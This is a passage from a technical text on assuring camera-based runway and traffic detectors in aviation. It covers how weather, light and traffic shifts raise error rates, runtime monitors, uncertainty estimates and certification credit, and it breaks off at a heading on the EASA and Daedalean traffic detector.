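A runway detector that passed its tests in summer may operate in more haze and low light in winter, and its error rate can triple even though its weights haven't changed. An assessor can often predict this increase from the original test results if the team recorded an error rate for each condition as well as the average.

### Three kinds of shift

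The earlier formula for weighting test results works for errors as well as for accuracy:

overall error = sum over all conditions of (share of the condition in operation × error rate in that condition)

In this illustrative case, one detector flies with two different mixes of conditions:

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of approaches in the test | Share on the winter schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5% | 90% | 55% |
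| Haze | 4% | 7% | 25% |
| Dusk | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Overall miss rate | | 0.97% | 2.9% |

Dusk accounts for a quarter of the misses in the test and more than half of them in winter.

A difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and tested and those in which it is used is called a distribution shift. The formula separates three kinds:

- The shares change, as in the table.
- The error rate within a condition changes. If the haze at a new airport is thicker and the detector misses 10% of runways in it instead of 4%, the overall miss rate rises from 0.97% to 1.39%, even with the original shares.
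- A new condition appears. If 2% of approaches now take place over snow, which the team never tested, the miss rate in snow could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate then lies somewhere between 0.95% and 2.95%.

People who work with air traffic data often call all of these "drift". *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) excludes input changes that do not affect how delays arise, but its general definition covers any significant difference in how inputs and outputs occur together. An applicant who reports drift should therefore say which term of the formula has changed.

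### When reweighting works

If only the share of approaches in each condition has changed, and the team knows the new shares, it can reweight its old results. Suppose the test in the table covered 10,000 independent approaches, with 45 misses in 9,000 clear-day approaches, 28 in 700 haze approaches and 24 in 300 dusk approaches. On the winter schedule, dusk makes up 20% of approaches instead of 3%, so each dusk result counts 6.7 times. Each haze result counts 3.6 times and each clear-day result 0.6 times. The weighted total is 287.5 misses in 10,000 approaches, or 2.9%.

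The new figure is less certain than the old one because more than half of it comes from 24 misses at dusk. Its standard error is 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the original 0.97%. The team should recalculate its statistical bound as well as the average.

Reweighting fails if the test contained no images of a condition, because there is no measured error rate to reweight. It also fails if the error rate within a condition has changed, which can go unnoticed when conditions are defined too broadly. For example, "haze" may have meant a visibility of about 9 km in the test but 5 km at the new airport, so the 4% error rate no longer applies. Narrower conditions reduce this problem but leave fewer test images in each.

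A change in how often conditions occur can also invalidate an earlier decision about coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* allows a team to leave out combinations of conditions with a negligible probability, if the authority accepts this. Such an exclusion holds only as long as the combination stays rare, so the team should check it again whenever the operation changes. Exclusions based on physics remain valid wherever the aircraft flies.

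### What weather and light do to an image

Haze and fog scatter light on its way to the camera and add a grey veil. In uniform haze, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance:

remaining contrast ≈ e^(−3 × distance / visibility)

Visibility here is the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. At 3 nautical miles, a runway keeps 43% of its contrast if the visibility is 20 km, but only 19% if it is 10 km. At 1 km, it keeps 74% even in the poorer visibility. Haze therefore mainly delays the first detection. That may be acceptable for a runway detector, which gets a better view every second, but it is more dangerous for a traffic detector because it shortens the warning time.

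*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of railway research, describes further effects on cameras. Rain, snow and hail make image brightness fluctuate and hide parts of the scene. Snow and ice can build up on the lens until they block the view completely, hail can damage the lens, and moisture from fog can condense on it. At night, fog scatters light back towards the camera and causes a veiling glare. An aircraft's own landing lights could cause the same glare.

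Snow can cover runway markings and make the runway the same colour as the fields. A low sun causes glare when it is ahead of the aircraft, and it casts long shadows from any direction. One such shadow disturbed the taxiing system TaxiNet. At night a runway keeps its shape, but as Chigot and colleagues point out, its texture and colours change and lights mark its outline. This leaves little usable information for a network that relies on the contrast between asphalt and grass.

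### Losses in runway detection

Chigot and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how night affects runway detection. Their detector trained on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its average precision (AP) at night. The day and night test sets showed the same eight airports, so the drop cannot come from a change of runways.

A detector trained only on simulated images, half of them night scenes, scored 57.6 by day and 43.2 at night. Adding real daytime photographs to its training set raised the daytime score by nine points but the night score by only 0.2. This result suggests that a large daytime data set would do little to support an application for approval of night landings.

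Bougacha and colleagues limited their runway dataset, LARD 2.0, to optimal weather because some of their image sources cannot show clouds or night scenes. Their detectors' high scores at new airports therefore apply only to good weather. The researchers plan to use the two flight simulators among their sources to vary clouds, light and seasons.

No published study seems to have tested large pretrained vision models on runway or aircraft images in different weather. These models are trained on far more varied images than any runway data set contains, so they may cope better with unfamiliar weather. But Chigot and colleagues' network was also pretrained on ordinary photographs, though on a much smaller scale, and its score still collapsed at night. An applicant who uses a large pretrained model should have to show that it helps in each condition.

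### Losses in aircraft detection

Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *AVOIDDS*, tested a traffic detector on single images and in complete encounters. They generated 72,000 images of other aircraft in X-Plane 11, divided equally among six types of cloud cover, four regions of the United States and three aircraft types. All the images were set between 8 am and 5 pm on 1 January.

They trained one detector on all these conditions and a second on 6,944 images from a single region, Palo Alto, before 3 pm and with little cloud. They then simulated 8,640 encounters with each detector. When the detector found the other aircraft, an existing avoidance system used that aircraft's position to command its own aircraft to climb or descend. They counted a near collision when the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

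| Condition | Broad training: recall | Broad training: near collisions | Narrow training: recall | Narrow training: precision | Narrow training: near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7% | 14.3% | 92.8% | 88.4% | 16.5% |
| Clear | 90.5% | 15.8% | 91.8% | 81.8% | 18.8% |
| High cirrus | 93.0% | 13.4% | 93.1% | 94.3% | 15.3% |
| Stratus | 84.6% | 14.2% | 91.2% | 82.9% | 17.4% |
| Midday | 90.7% | 14.0% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 14.8% |
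| Late afternoon | 89.7% | 14.9% | 93.0% | 76.7% | 18.1% |

The narrowly trained detector found slightly more aircraft than the broadly trained one, even in conditions missing from its training, but it raised more false alarms. In late afternoon, 23% of its detections were not aircraft, compared with less than 1% for the broadly trained detector. A team that measured only missed aircraft would have concluded that the change in conditions did no harm.

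The detector had low precision in clear weather, even though its training set included clear weather. Much of this apparent weather effect may be due to location, because the clear test images came from all four regions and all hours, and the detector's precision was 98.4% in Palo Alto and 81.9% in Boston.

Weather affected the broadly trained detector less over a whole encounter than on single images. Under stratus cloud it found 8 percentage points fewer aircraft than under high cirrus, but the near-collision rate was only 0.8 points higher. The standard error for each type of cloud is about 0.9 points, so this difference may be chance. A likely reason for the small effect is that the detector processes many images of the same aircraft during an encounter, so a few extra scattered misses seldom matter. Smyers and colleagues also note that the detector found the Boeing 737 most easily, yet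 encounters with the smaller King Air ended in fewer near collisions.

The link is also weak because the images and the encounters covered different distances. Based on the distribution the researchers used, fewer than 1% of the light aircraft in the images were more than 1,500 metres away. In the encounters, the aircraft started several kilometres apart and came within 1,500 metres of each other only about 11 to 16 seconds before they passed. The image test therefore provides little evidence of how well the system detects other aircraft early, when they are easiest to avoid.

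AVOIDDS contains no fog, rain, snow or night, so the evidence for those conditions comes from neighbouring fields. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to pictures of drones taken from the ground. The detector's AP was 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. If a traffic detector behaves similarly, a single miss rate for "haze" will be misleading, because the rate may be low in thin haze and close to 100% in thick haze.

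Low light may impair detection more than rain does. In *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that search for people from drones, three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain and all of it in low light. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that a road traffic detector was also least stable at night, while in fog it still found large vehicles. A team can use these results to decide which conditions to test first, but the numbers do not apply to aircraft, which are often much smaller in the picture than a bus.

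### Traffic density

Even if a traffic detector's error rate stays the same, more traffic means more misses:

missed encounters per hour = encounters per hour × probability of missing an encounter

In the earlier illustrative case, the detector was allowed to miss one close encounter in 100 because such encounters came only once in 1,000 hours. If the operator moves to a busy training area with an encounter every 200 hours, the detector may miss only one in 500. To show this at 95% confidence, the team needs about 1,500 staged encounters without a miss instead of 299. Across a whole airspace, encounters grow faster than traffic because twice as many aircraft form about four times as many pairs.

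Dense traffic can also change the probability of missing an encounter. Two distant aircraft may overlap in the image, so the tracker may treat them as one or confuse their paths. The crew has less time to check each alert, and an avoidance manoeuvre can lead towards a third aircraft. A test with one intruder at a time, such as AVOIDDS, cannot measure these effects.

The number of aircraft is a poor guide to how they encounter one another. López-Martín and Zanin (2024), in *Large-scale Analysis of Trajectory Interaction Networks in Europe*, linked every pair of flights that came within 10 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically, and described each day's network of links with six measures, such as how widely the number of links varied between flights. Before March 2020, the number of flights explained only 35% to 61% of the variation in these measures. Adding the day of the week,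 the month and the year raised this to between 80% and 96%. The researchers suggest that routes matter, because weekend and summer flights connect different airports. An applicant who wants to apply test results from one region to another should therefore compare the types of encounter as well as their number.

### Encounter models and risk ratios

Engineers describe the types of encounter in an encounter model, a set of probability distributions for speeds, headings and miss distances. They draw thousands of encounters from it and simulate each one with and without the avoidance system:

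risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it

In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) tested their system, which steers a drone away from other aircraft using only cameras. They simulated 12,000 encounters in ten combinations of cloud and time of day, and flew real tests in which the aircraft closed at up to 144 km/h. They based their measures, including the risk ratio, on standards from RTCA, a US aviation standards body. A risk ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine out of ten near collisions.

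The risk ratio depended heavily on the background. In simulation, it was 0.10 when the other aircraft was above the horizon and 0.91 when it was below. In the corresponding flight tests, none of the six encounters above the horizon ended in a near collision, but four of the six below it did. Half of the simulated encounters were below the horizon, which gives an overall ratio of 0.51. The same system would have a ratio of 0.26 if 20% of encounters were below the horizon, and 0.75 if 80% were. An applicant could therefore lower the ratio substantially by choosing an encounter model with fewer encounters below the horizon. A change in traffic could raise it, for example if more drones began to fly low over fields and towns.

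Kapoor and colleagues call their system robust to weather and lighting because its overall risk ratios stayed below those of a drone with no avoidance. That is a weak standard, and they report that detection failures raised the risk ratio in some weather. An assessor should ask for the risk ratio in each weather and lighting condition.

The choice of encounters can also hide dangers that the system itself creates. In AVOIDDS, every encounter would end in a near collision if neither aircraft reacted, so the near-collision rate of 14.3% is also a risk ratio of 0.143. For the same reason, the simulation cannot show whether the system would turn a safe pass into a near collision. An encounter model for certification should include many encounters in which the aircraft would miss each other even if neither reacted.

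Even with a good risk ratio, near collisions increase with traffic density. If encounters become five times as frequent and the ratio stays at 0.1, near collisions also become five times as frequent.

### The traffic collapse of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test whether relationships in air traffic data hold when volume changes greatly. For each day of the week, López-Martín and Zanin fitted a line between the number of flights and each of their six measures, using data from before 13 March 2020. They then compared days from before and after that date that had similar numbers of flights. The later days did not fit the earlier lines, so the pandemic had changed how flights encountered each other as well as how many there were. Reweighting by traffic volume would not have corrected a forecast based on those lines.

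By summer 2021, European traffic had recovered to 60% or 70% of its 2019 level. According to International Airport Review's *EUROCONTROL data shows shorter and improved taxi-out times*, some of the longest taxi times before take-off had fallen by seven to nine minutes. Queues were shorter, and airports needed distant stands less. A model trained on 2019 data would probably have overestimated taxi times.

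Both examples are most relevant to the encounter models, which engineers build from past traffic. A risk ratio calculated with 2019 encounters may not have applied in 2021, even if the detector's performance had not changed. Neither example measures the errors of a learned perception model.

### Slow changes

Some changes are so gradual that no single flight looks unusual. For example, when airports repaint their runways, the new markings may be in slightly different places. Bougacha and colleagues found that errors in the recorded positions of runway corners could be larger where airports had renewed the markings. Such errors matter in flight as well as in training. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to find points on the runway, and software then calculates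 the aircraft's position from the recorded coordinates of those points. If the coordinates are out of date, the calculated position will be wrong even when the network finds every point perfectly.

New types of drone can shorten the warning time. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that their detector reliably finds an aircraft up to about 163 times its frontal diagonal away, where it spans 14 pixels. For the six-rotor drone in their tests, that distance is 287 metres, which leaves about 14 seconds at a closing speed of 20 metres per second. A drone half a metre across its frontal diagonal would come into range at 82 metres, leaving about 4 seconds at the same speed. The 14-pixel limit comes from results with a helicopter, so it may not hold for a drone of another shape.

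There seems to be little published evidence on how ageing cameras affect these detectors. A scratched window, an unfocused lens or a noisier sensor could raise the error rate in every condition. Reweighting would not correct for this, because the share of each condition has not changed. Maintenance staff could regularly photograph a reference chart and compare the image's sharpness and noise with the limits the team used in its stability tests. A replacement camera of a different model would need the same check before its first flight.

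### What an assessor can require

An assessor who expects a shift can narrow the ODD. If the operator stops using the illustrative detector at dusk, its miss rate on the remaining winter approaches is 1.6% instead of 2.9%, but the crew has to do without it on one approach in five. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues) describes a systematic way to set such limits for air traffic control tools, such as one that helps controllers space landing aircraft. They use independent data to check whether the model meets its target error rate for, say, each runway or aircraft type. Where it does not, a simpler and more cautious rule takes over. This works well for a controller's tool, which has data on the runway and aircraft type, but less well for a light aircraft that cannot measure haze.

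A team that tests at the worst condition doesn't need to know how often each condition occurs. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the illustrative detector will miss no more than 8% of runways in any mix of clear days, haze and dusk. De Petris and colleagues aim for something similar by asking for error rates that are constant across combinations of conditions. However, a detector tested this way may fail a requirement it would meet in almost any real operation. The worst condition can also depend on the measure. For the broadly trained AVOIDDS detector, recall was lowest under stratus cloud, but near collisions were most frequent in clear air. For haze, the team should test at the lowest visibility in the ODD, because performance may drop sharply near that limit.

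An assessor can set a margin on the tested miss rate by asking for the highest shares of haze and dusk that any operator might plausibly meet and calculating the miss rate for that mix. If the winter schedule is the hardest plausible case, a detector with a tested rate of 0.97% needs a margin of about a factor of three. De Petris and colleagues instead add a margin to each prediction. A second model learns how much to add so that, for example, the result is too low in only 2% of cases. A traffic detector could similarly treat other aircraft as closer than they appear. But a margin learned from old data may be too small after conditions shift, and no margin calculated from tested conditions covers an untested one.

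The assessor has to require new data for a new condition or for a changed error rate within an old one. The model's confidence cannot replace that data. Valentin and colleagues warn that confidence can be high on unfamiliar images even when the answer is badly wrong. If the detector fails on the new data, the team will probably have to retrain it. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection.

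Like other repairs, retraining for bad weather can make the detector worse in other conditions. In the fog experiment with drones, training on foggy images improved detection at every fog level but reduced accuracy in clear air by 9.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the operator's weather. Suppose retraining cuts the illustrative detector's miss rate in haze from 4% to 2% but raises it on clear days from 0.5% to 0.6%. On the winter schedule, the overall miss rate falls from 2.9% to 2.4%. For an operator in a dry region, with 97% clear days, 1% haze and 2% dusk, it rises from 0.69% to 0.76%.

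## Detecting in flight that the model can no longer be trusted

A ban on using a detector at dusk or in thick haze works only if the crew or the aircraft can tell when it applies. Applicants therefore add runtime monitors, which are separate functions that check during the flight whether to trust the model's input or output. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, EASA's guidance lists three things to monitor: the model's input, its output, and its "situation representation". For a neural network, the paper interprets "situation representation" as the internal features the network computes between input and output.

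| Monitor | What it uses | Rule | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Position, attitude, time and other measurements | Every value must lie within its ODD range | Conditions that no sensor measures |
| OoD detector | The image, or the network's internal features | They must resemble those from training | Ordinary-looking images that the model gets wrong |
| Predictive uncertainty | The model's estimate of its own error | The estimate must stay below a limit | Confident errors on unfamiliar images |
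| Consistency check | The output, plus geometry, a map or another sensor | They must agree within a tolerance | Errors that agree with one another |

### Checking the flight conditions and the image

For a runway detector, Dario and colleagues use an ODD check that rejects any image taken outside the permitted approach cone. They assume that satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position and inertial sensors give its attitude. The check needs only a few fixed rules, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. However, it could not detect the fog, blur and noise that the researchers added to 2,212 test images, because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same.

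The researchers' out-of-distribution (OoD) detector examines the image itself, measuring its brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which is higher when pixel values are more varied. For each property, they set limits that exclude the most extreme training values, for example 1% of them. If each property's limits exclude 1% of ordinary images, the four together will flag between 1% and 4%, depending on how many images fall outside more than one property's limits.

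Cima and colleagues suggest measuring such properties in parts of the image as well, because glare may hide only the corner that contains another aircraft. They also warn that software which brightens dark images to a standard level can mislead a monitor, because the image then has normal brightness but may still lack the detail of a well-lit one.

A few such properties give little information about what an image shows, so a motorway in good light could pass all four checks. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Cima and colleagues point out that a mismatch in the compressed numbers is evidence of a mismatch in the images, but a match does not show that the images are familiar.

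Other detectors use the internal features of the network they monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* breaks these features down into 512 recurring patterns. It treats a pattern as related to the runway if it appears about equally often in images from four different sources. Otherwise, it treats the pattern as style, such as a simulator's textures. A simple classifier then checks which patterns are present in an image. It rejects the image by default, and each useful pattern it finds can only make acceptance more likely.

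With only 34 patterns, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen image with a runway has a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen image without one. The result is good, but the test was easy because the images to be rejected were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test does not show whether the monitor would reject an image of a visible runway whose corners the network misplaces in glare.

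A model can be wrong about a familiar image and right about an unfamiliar one, so Dario and colleagues judge monitors by three shares: dangerous images the monitor rejects, dangerous images it accepts, and good images it rejects unnecessarily. An applicant who reports only how well a monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar images has not shown that it catches the model's mistakes.

### Predictive uncertainty

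A network can also estimate how likely or how large its own error is. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning they match the errors that actually occur. For example, if a calibrated traffic detector gives 70% confidence to a set of detections, about 70% of them are real aircraft. Cima and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks fairly well calibrated and a 2017 study that found newer, larger ones were not. Developers can often correct poor calibration after training by using the validation set to rescale the confidence values.

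Uncertainty estimates have to be sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that they are small on easy images and large on difficult ones. A forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated over a year and still be no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a statistical guarantee, whatever the network or the shape of its errors. Suppose a team has 999 labelled calibration images that played no part in training, and wants a margin that contains the true runway corner 95% of the time:

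1. Measure the network's corner error in each calibration image.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If it is 3 pixels, draw a margin of 3 pixels around every new prediction.

Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to runway detectors. The guarantee holds only if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Frames from the same landing break this condition, and so does a change from summer to winter. The 95% is also an average, so a margin that contains the corner in 97.9% of clear images but only 40% of dusk images still reaches it if dusk makes up 5% of the images.

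An error margin can work as a monitor only if it varies from image to image. To make it vary, the team can divide each calibration error by the error that the network predicted for that image, and rank the results. The margin then widens on images where the network predicts a large error, and the system can withhold its output when the margin is too wide for a landing.

### A landing system that checks its own output

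Valentin and colleagues combine predicted uncertainty with a consistency check. Their network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image crop containing the runway and scores each cell of a coarse grid for each of the runway's four corners. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and estimates each corner's position as the weighted average of the cell positions, which can fall between two pixels. It also outputs a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation σ for each corner.

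Nobody can label the correct σ for an image, so the network learns it through the cost function. For each coordinate, leaving out constants, the standard form is:

cost = error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 4 pixels, the loss is 8.0 with a σ of 1 and only 1.9 with a σ of 4. If the error is half a pixel, the losses for those two values are 0.1 and 1.4. Over many images, the loss is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical error on images of that kind.

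The consistency check comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver in contact with more satellites than it needs can test whether all the signals agree on one position. Here it works as follows:

1. Software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
2. It calculates where the real runway corners would appear in an image taken from that position.
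3. It divides the gap between each predicted and calculated coordinate by σ, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 1.
4. If the sum exceeds a limit, it rejects all four corners.

Four corners give eight coordinates. Estimating position and attitude uses six, which leaves two for the check. If the values of σ are right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.2 in 1% of healthy images.

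On the validation images, the average corner error was 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels for the three standard networks the researchers built on, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All versions processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. The predicted σ was typically about 1 pixel, and the researchers suggest increasing it by about 20% for safety-critical use. If real errors are 20% larger than σ, a limit meant to reject 1% of healthy images will reject about 4%.

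In the researchers' formula, a larger σ makes the sum smaller, so the check becomes less sensitive. Raising every σ by 20% divides the sum by 1.44, which reduces false rejections but makes real faults harder to find. The researchers nevertheless say that it is safer for σ to be slightly too large than too small, because the check then stays sensitive.

To test the check, the researchers simulated a common failure in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Their plot shows a clear separation between the sums for these faulty cases and those for healthy images, but they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any particular limit. An error of 184 metres is also large, and smaller ones would be harder to distinguish.

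The half-pixel errors are probably optimistic, because the researchers split the images at random and the same runways are likely to appear in both training and validation. A later model from the same laboratory, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, had an average error of 1.6 pixels on its training images but 4.4 on its test images. According to that paper, errors above two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

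Some faults pass the check however large they are. If all four corners move by the same amount in the same direction, they still fit an aircraft pointing slightly differently, so the sum stays close to zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated.

### Why most alarms can be false

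Monitors look for rare events, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of frames are out of range, and that a monitor flags 95% of these and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 frames, the expected numbers are:

| | Out of range | In range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

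Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct. Catching every out-of-range frame would barely change that share. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 49%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to 90%.

At ten frames per second, this monitor raises about 360 false flags an hour, or one in every 100 frames. A designer can ignore isolated ones by requiring three flagged frames in a row. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But false flags cluster, as misses do. If a false flag is followed by another 90% of the time, 0.81% of frames still complete a run of three, compared with the 1% that are falsely flagged, so the rule removes few of them.

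The share of correct alarms also depends on the weather. If 20% of frames on a winter schedule are out of range, 96% of this monitor's alarms are correct. A crew that learned to ignore the alarm in summer may keep ignoring it in winter, when it is nearly always correct.

How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. If a false alarm only blanks the runway display for a tenth of a second, the pilot may not notice. But a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would make the system unusable if each alarm triggered a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away.

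### After the alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system may withhold its output, rely briefly on the last good estimate, alert the crew, or switch to another function. In the last arrangement, called run-time assurance, a monitor supervises a complex function, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function when the monitor detects a problem. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) defines such an architecture for functions not developed to aerospace standards. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests with small uncrewed aircraft in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot, and either the system or the pilot could carry out the emergency action.

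A crew needs time to respond to an alarm. A light aircraft flying at 70 knots on a 3° glide path takes about 32 seconds to descend the last 200 feet, and about 8 seconds to descend the last 50. Suppose the monitor needs one second to confirm a fault and the pilot needs five to notice the alarm, look outside and decide. If the fault begins at 50 feet, the pilot has about two seconds left to act. The five seconds is an assumption, and an applicant would have to measure the pilot's response time in a simulator, including on approaches in haze.

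In some phases of flight there is nothing safe to switch to. Cima and colleagues point out that a taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but standing still on a runway may not be safe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, examines a harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed an input filter and a neural network, and the flight management system announces a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

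Their safety assessment rates both wrong steering and the loss of steering as Catastrophic. If the filters reject unfamiliar images from all three cameras, the aircraft avoids the risk of wrong steering but loses steering, which is rated equally severe. The ten-cycle rule also delays the announcement. At an illustrative ten cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second travels 60 metres during that delay.

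### Safety nets

Engineers can get a much stronger guarantee if they can list every input with its correct answer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. As with ACAS Xu, small neural networks compress a large table of correct advice but get some entries wrong. A full table for such a system needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

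The researchers ran the networks on every point in the tables and, wherever a network was wrong, stored the correct advice in a smaller lookup table called the safety net. In flight, a check module searches this table first, and the system uses the network's advice only if the table doesn't contain the current encounter.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
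| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

On a workstation, each piece of advice took less than 60 microseconds on average, while the real systems update about once a second.

The combination matches the original table at every listed point. Real encounters fall between these points, so the system rounds each one to the nearest point, and the guarantee does not cover any harm from the rounding. An earlier safety net by other researchers covered continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The HCAS tables are also far smaller than those of a complete system. One part has 53,792 points, whereas the researchers estimate about 1.2 billion for the equivalent part of the full system.

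For this narrow class of problem, a safety net gives an applicant a clear argument for certification. Christensen and colleagues argue that the generalisation gap, which applicants must bound to meet EASA's objective LM-04, is zero by construction because they checked every listed point. Their argument holds only for the listed points, so an applicant would still have to justify the rounding.

No such list exists for camera images, so a safety net cannot correct a runway detector. It could choose the manoeuvre after a traffic detector has located the other aircraft, but if the detector reported the wrong position, the advice would be correct for that position and might be wrong for the actual one. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all aircraft broadcast their positions.

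### Shared blind spots

The main objection to learned monitors is that they may fail on the same images as the model. If the training data contain no low-sun approaches, a second network trained on the same data to predict the model's errors has no examples showing that low sun causes errors. A monitor that takes the model's features as input has a similar weakness. If the model responds to motorway edges as it does to runway edges, the monitor receives the same misleading features and will probably accept them.

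The objection is weaker for a detector that flags only unfamiliar images. A lack of low-sun images makes such a detector more likely to raise an alarm in low sun, as long as it measures something that glare changes, such as brightness. The detector offers no protection when an image looks familiar but the network misreads it.

Duplicating the same kind of model gives limited protection. In the system that Paul and colleagues analysed, the three networks use cameras in different positions, so dirt on one camera should not affect the other two, but darkness affects all three. The squared error of the network they chose was more than four times as high at night as in the worst of the three daytime conditions. If the three networks make similar mistakes, their outputs agree and the system gives no warning.

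Independent sensors and simpler logic are a better answer. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system with three checks. Satellite and inertial navigation detect when the aircraft strays too far, a conventional vision algorithm separately locates the centreline, and an autoencoder detects unfamiliar images. The designers did not rely on the autoencoder to enforce safety. Satellite navigation does not depend on sunlight or paint, so the same conditions are unlikely to make it and the camera fail together.

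Independent checks have limits too. A position check accurate to ten metres can detect that the network has placed a runway 184 metres from its true position, but it can't detect an error of three metres. If the camera system and the navigation check use the same runway coordinates, a mistake in those coordinates affects both. For traffic detection, an independent check may not exist. A glider without a transponder sends no signal to compare with the image, and a small aircraft is unlikely to carry radar. Cima and colleagues argue that recognising the danger can be as hard as the original task, and that a monitor that complex may need as much assurance as the model. They add that even a perfect monitor only reports failures and does not make the model work.

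### What certification credit a monitor can earn

A monitor can reduce how often a wrong output reaches the pilot without a warning:

undetected failures per hour = failures per hour × share that the monitor misses

Suppose a runway detector gives misleading guidance once in 1,000 flight hours. To stay within the usual limit for a Major failure, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the monitor can miss at most one failure in 100. To show this with 95% confidence, the team must test the monitor on 299 independent failures, and it must catch them all. For a Hazardous failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor can miss at most one in 10,000, and the same test takes about 30,000 failures. The test failures must also resemble those that occur in service, so applying one simulated fault to every image is not enough. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation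 Strategies*, likewise find it difficult to assess properly how well run-time monitoring works.

Applicants would also like to use a monitor to lower the network's development assurance level. Supporters of run-time assurance have long hoped for something similar. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) stated the aim of developing the ASTM standard until the FAA agreed that such monitors were sufficient. ASTM still expects the 2021 edition to help gain acceptance for functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods, but that edition covers only uncrewed aircraft.

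Cima and colleagues reject that use of a monitor. They propose a high assurance level for the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution monitor together, and say that adding a recovery function cannot lower that level. They leave open whether later work could find a way to credit run-time assurance. They also note that EASA did not recognise the standard's 2017 edition as an acceptable means of compliance.

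*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report published in June 2026, considers run-time assurance as one of several ways to reduce risk. It also covers contingency management, or planning what an aircraft does after something goes wrong. The report calls for new standards and certification processes for AI, and for more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project ended in September 2024, before most of the monitors described here appeared. Those monitors supply some of the missing techniques, but they do not settle how much credit an authority should give them, so the report's call for new standards still applies.

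Until such standards exist, the case for giving a monitor credit is strongest where a missing output does much less harm than a wrong one. If the runway display goes blank on a clear day, the pilot can land by looking outside, so a monitor that blanks the display when the guidance is misleading makes the approach safer. The same monitor helps less in haze, and it would add almost no safety to the runway alignment system, where losing the output is as dangerous as getting it wrong.

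## Certification projects so far, and evidence after entry into service

The difference between a missing output and a wrong one also mattered when EASA and Daedalean assessed a visual traffic detector in 2020 and 2021. Cima and colleagues describe using the detector either to show traffic to a pilot or to send its output to the flight computer of an aircraft that flies itself.

### The EASA and Daedalean traffic detector

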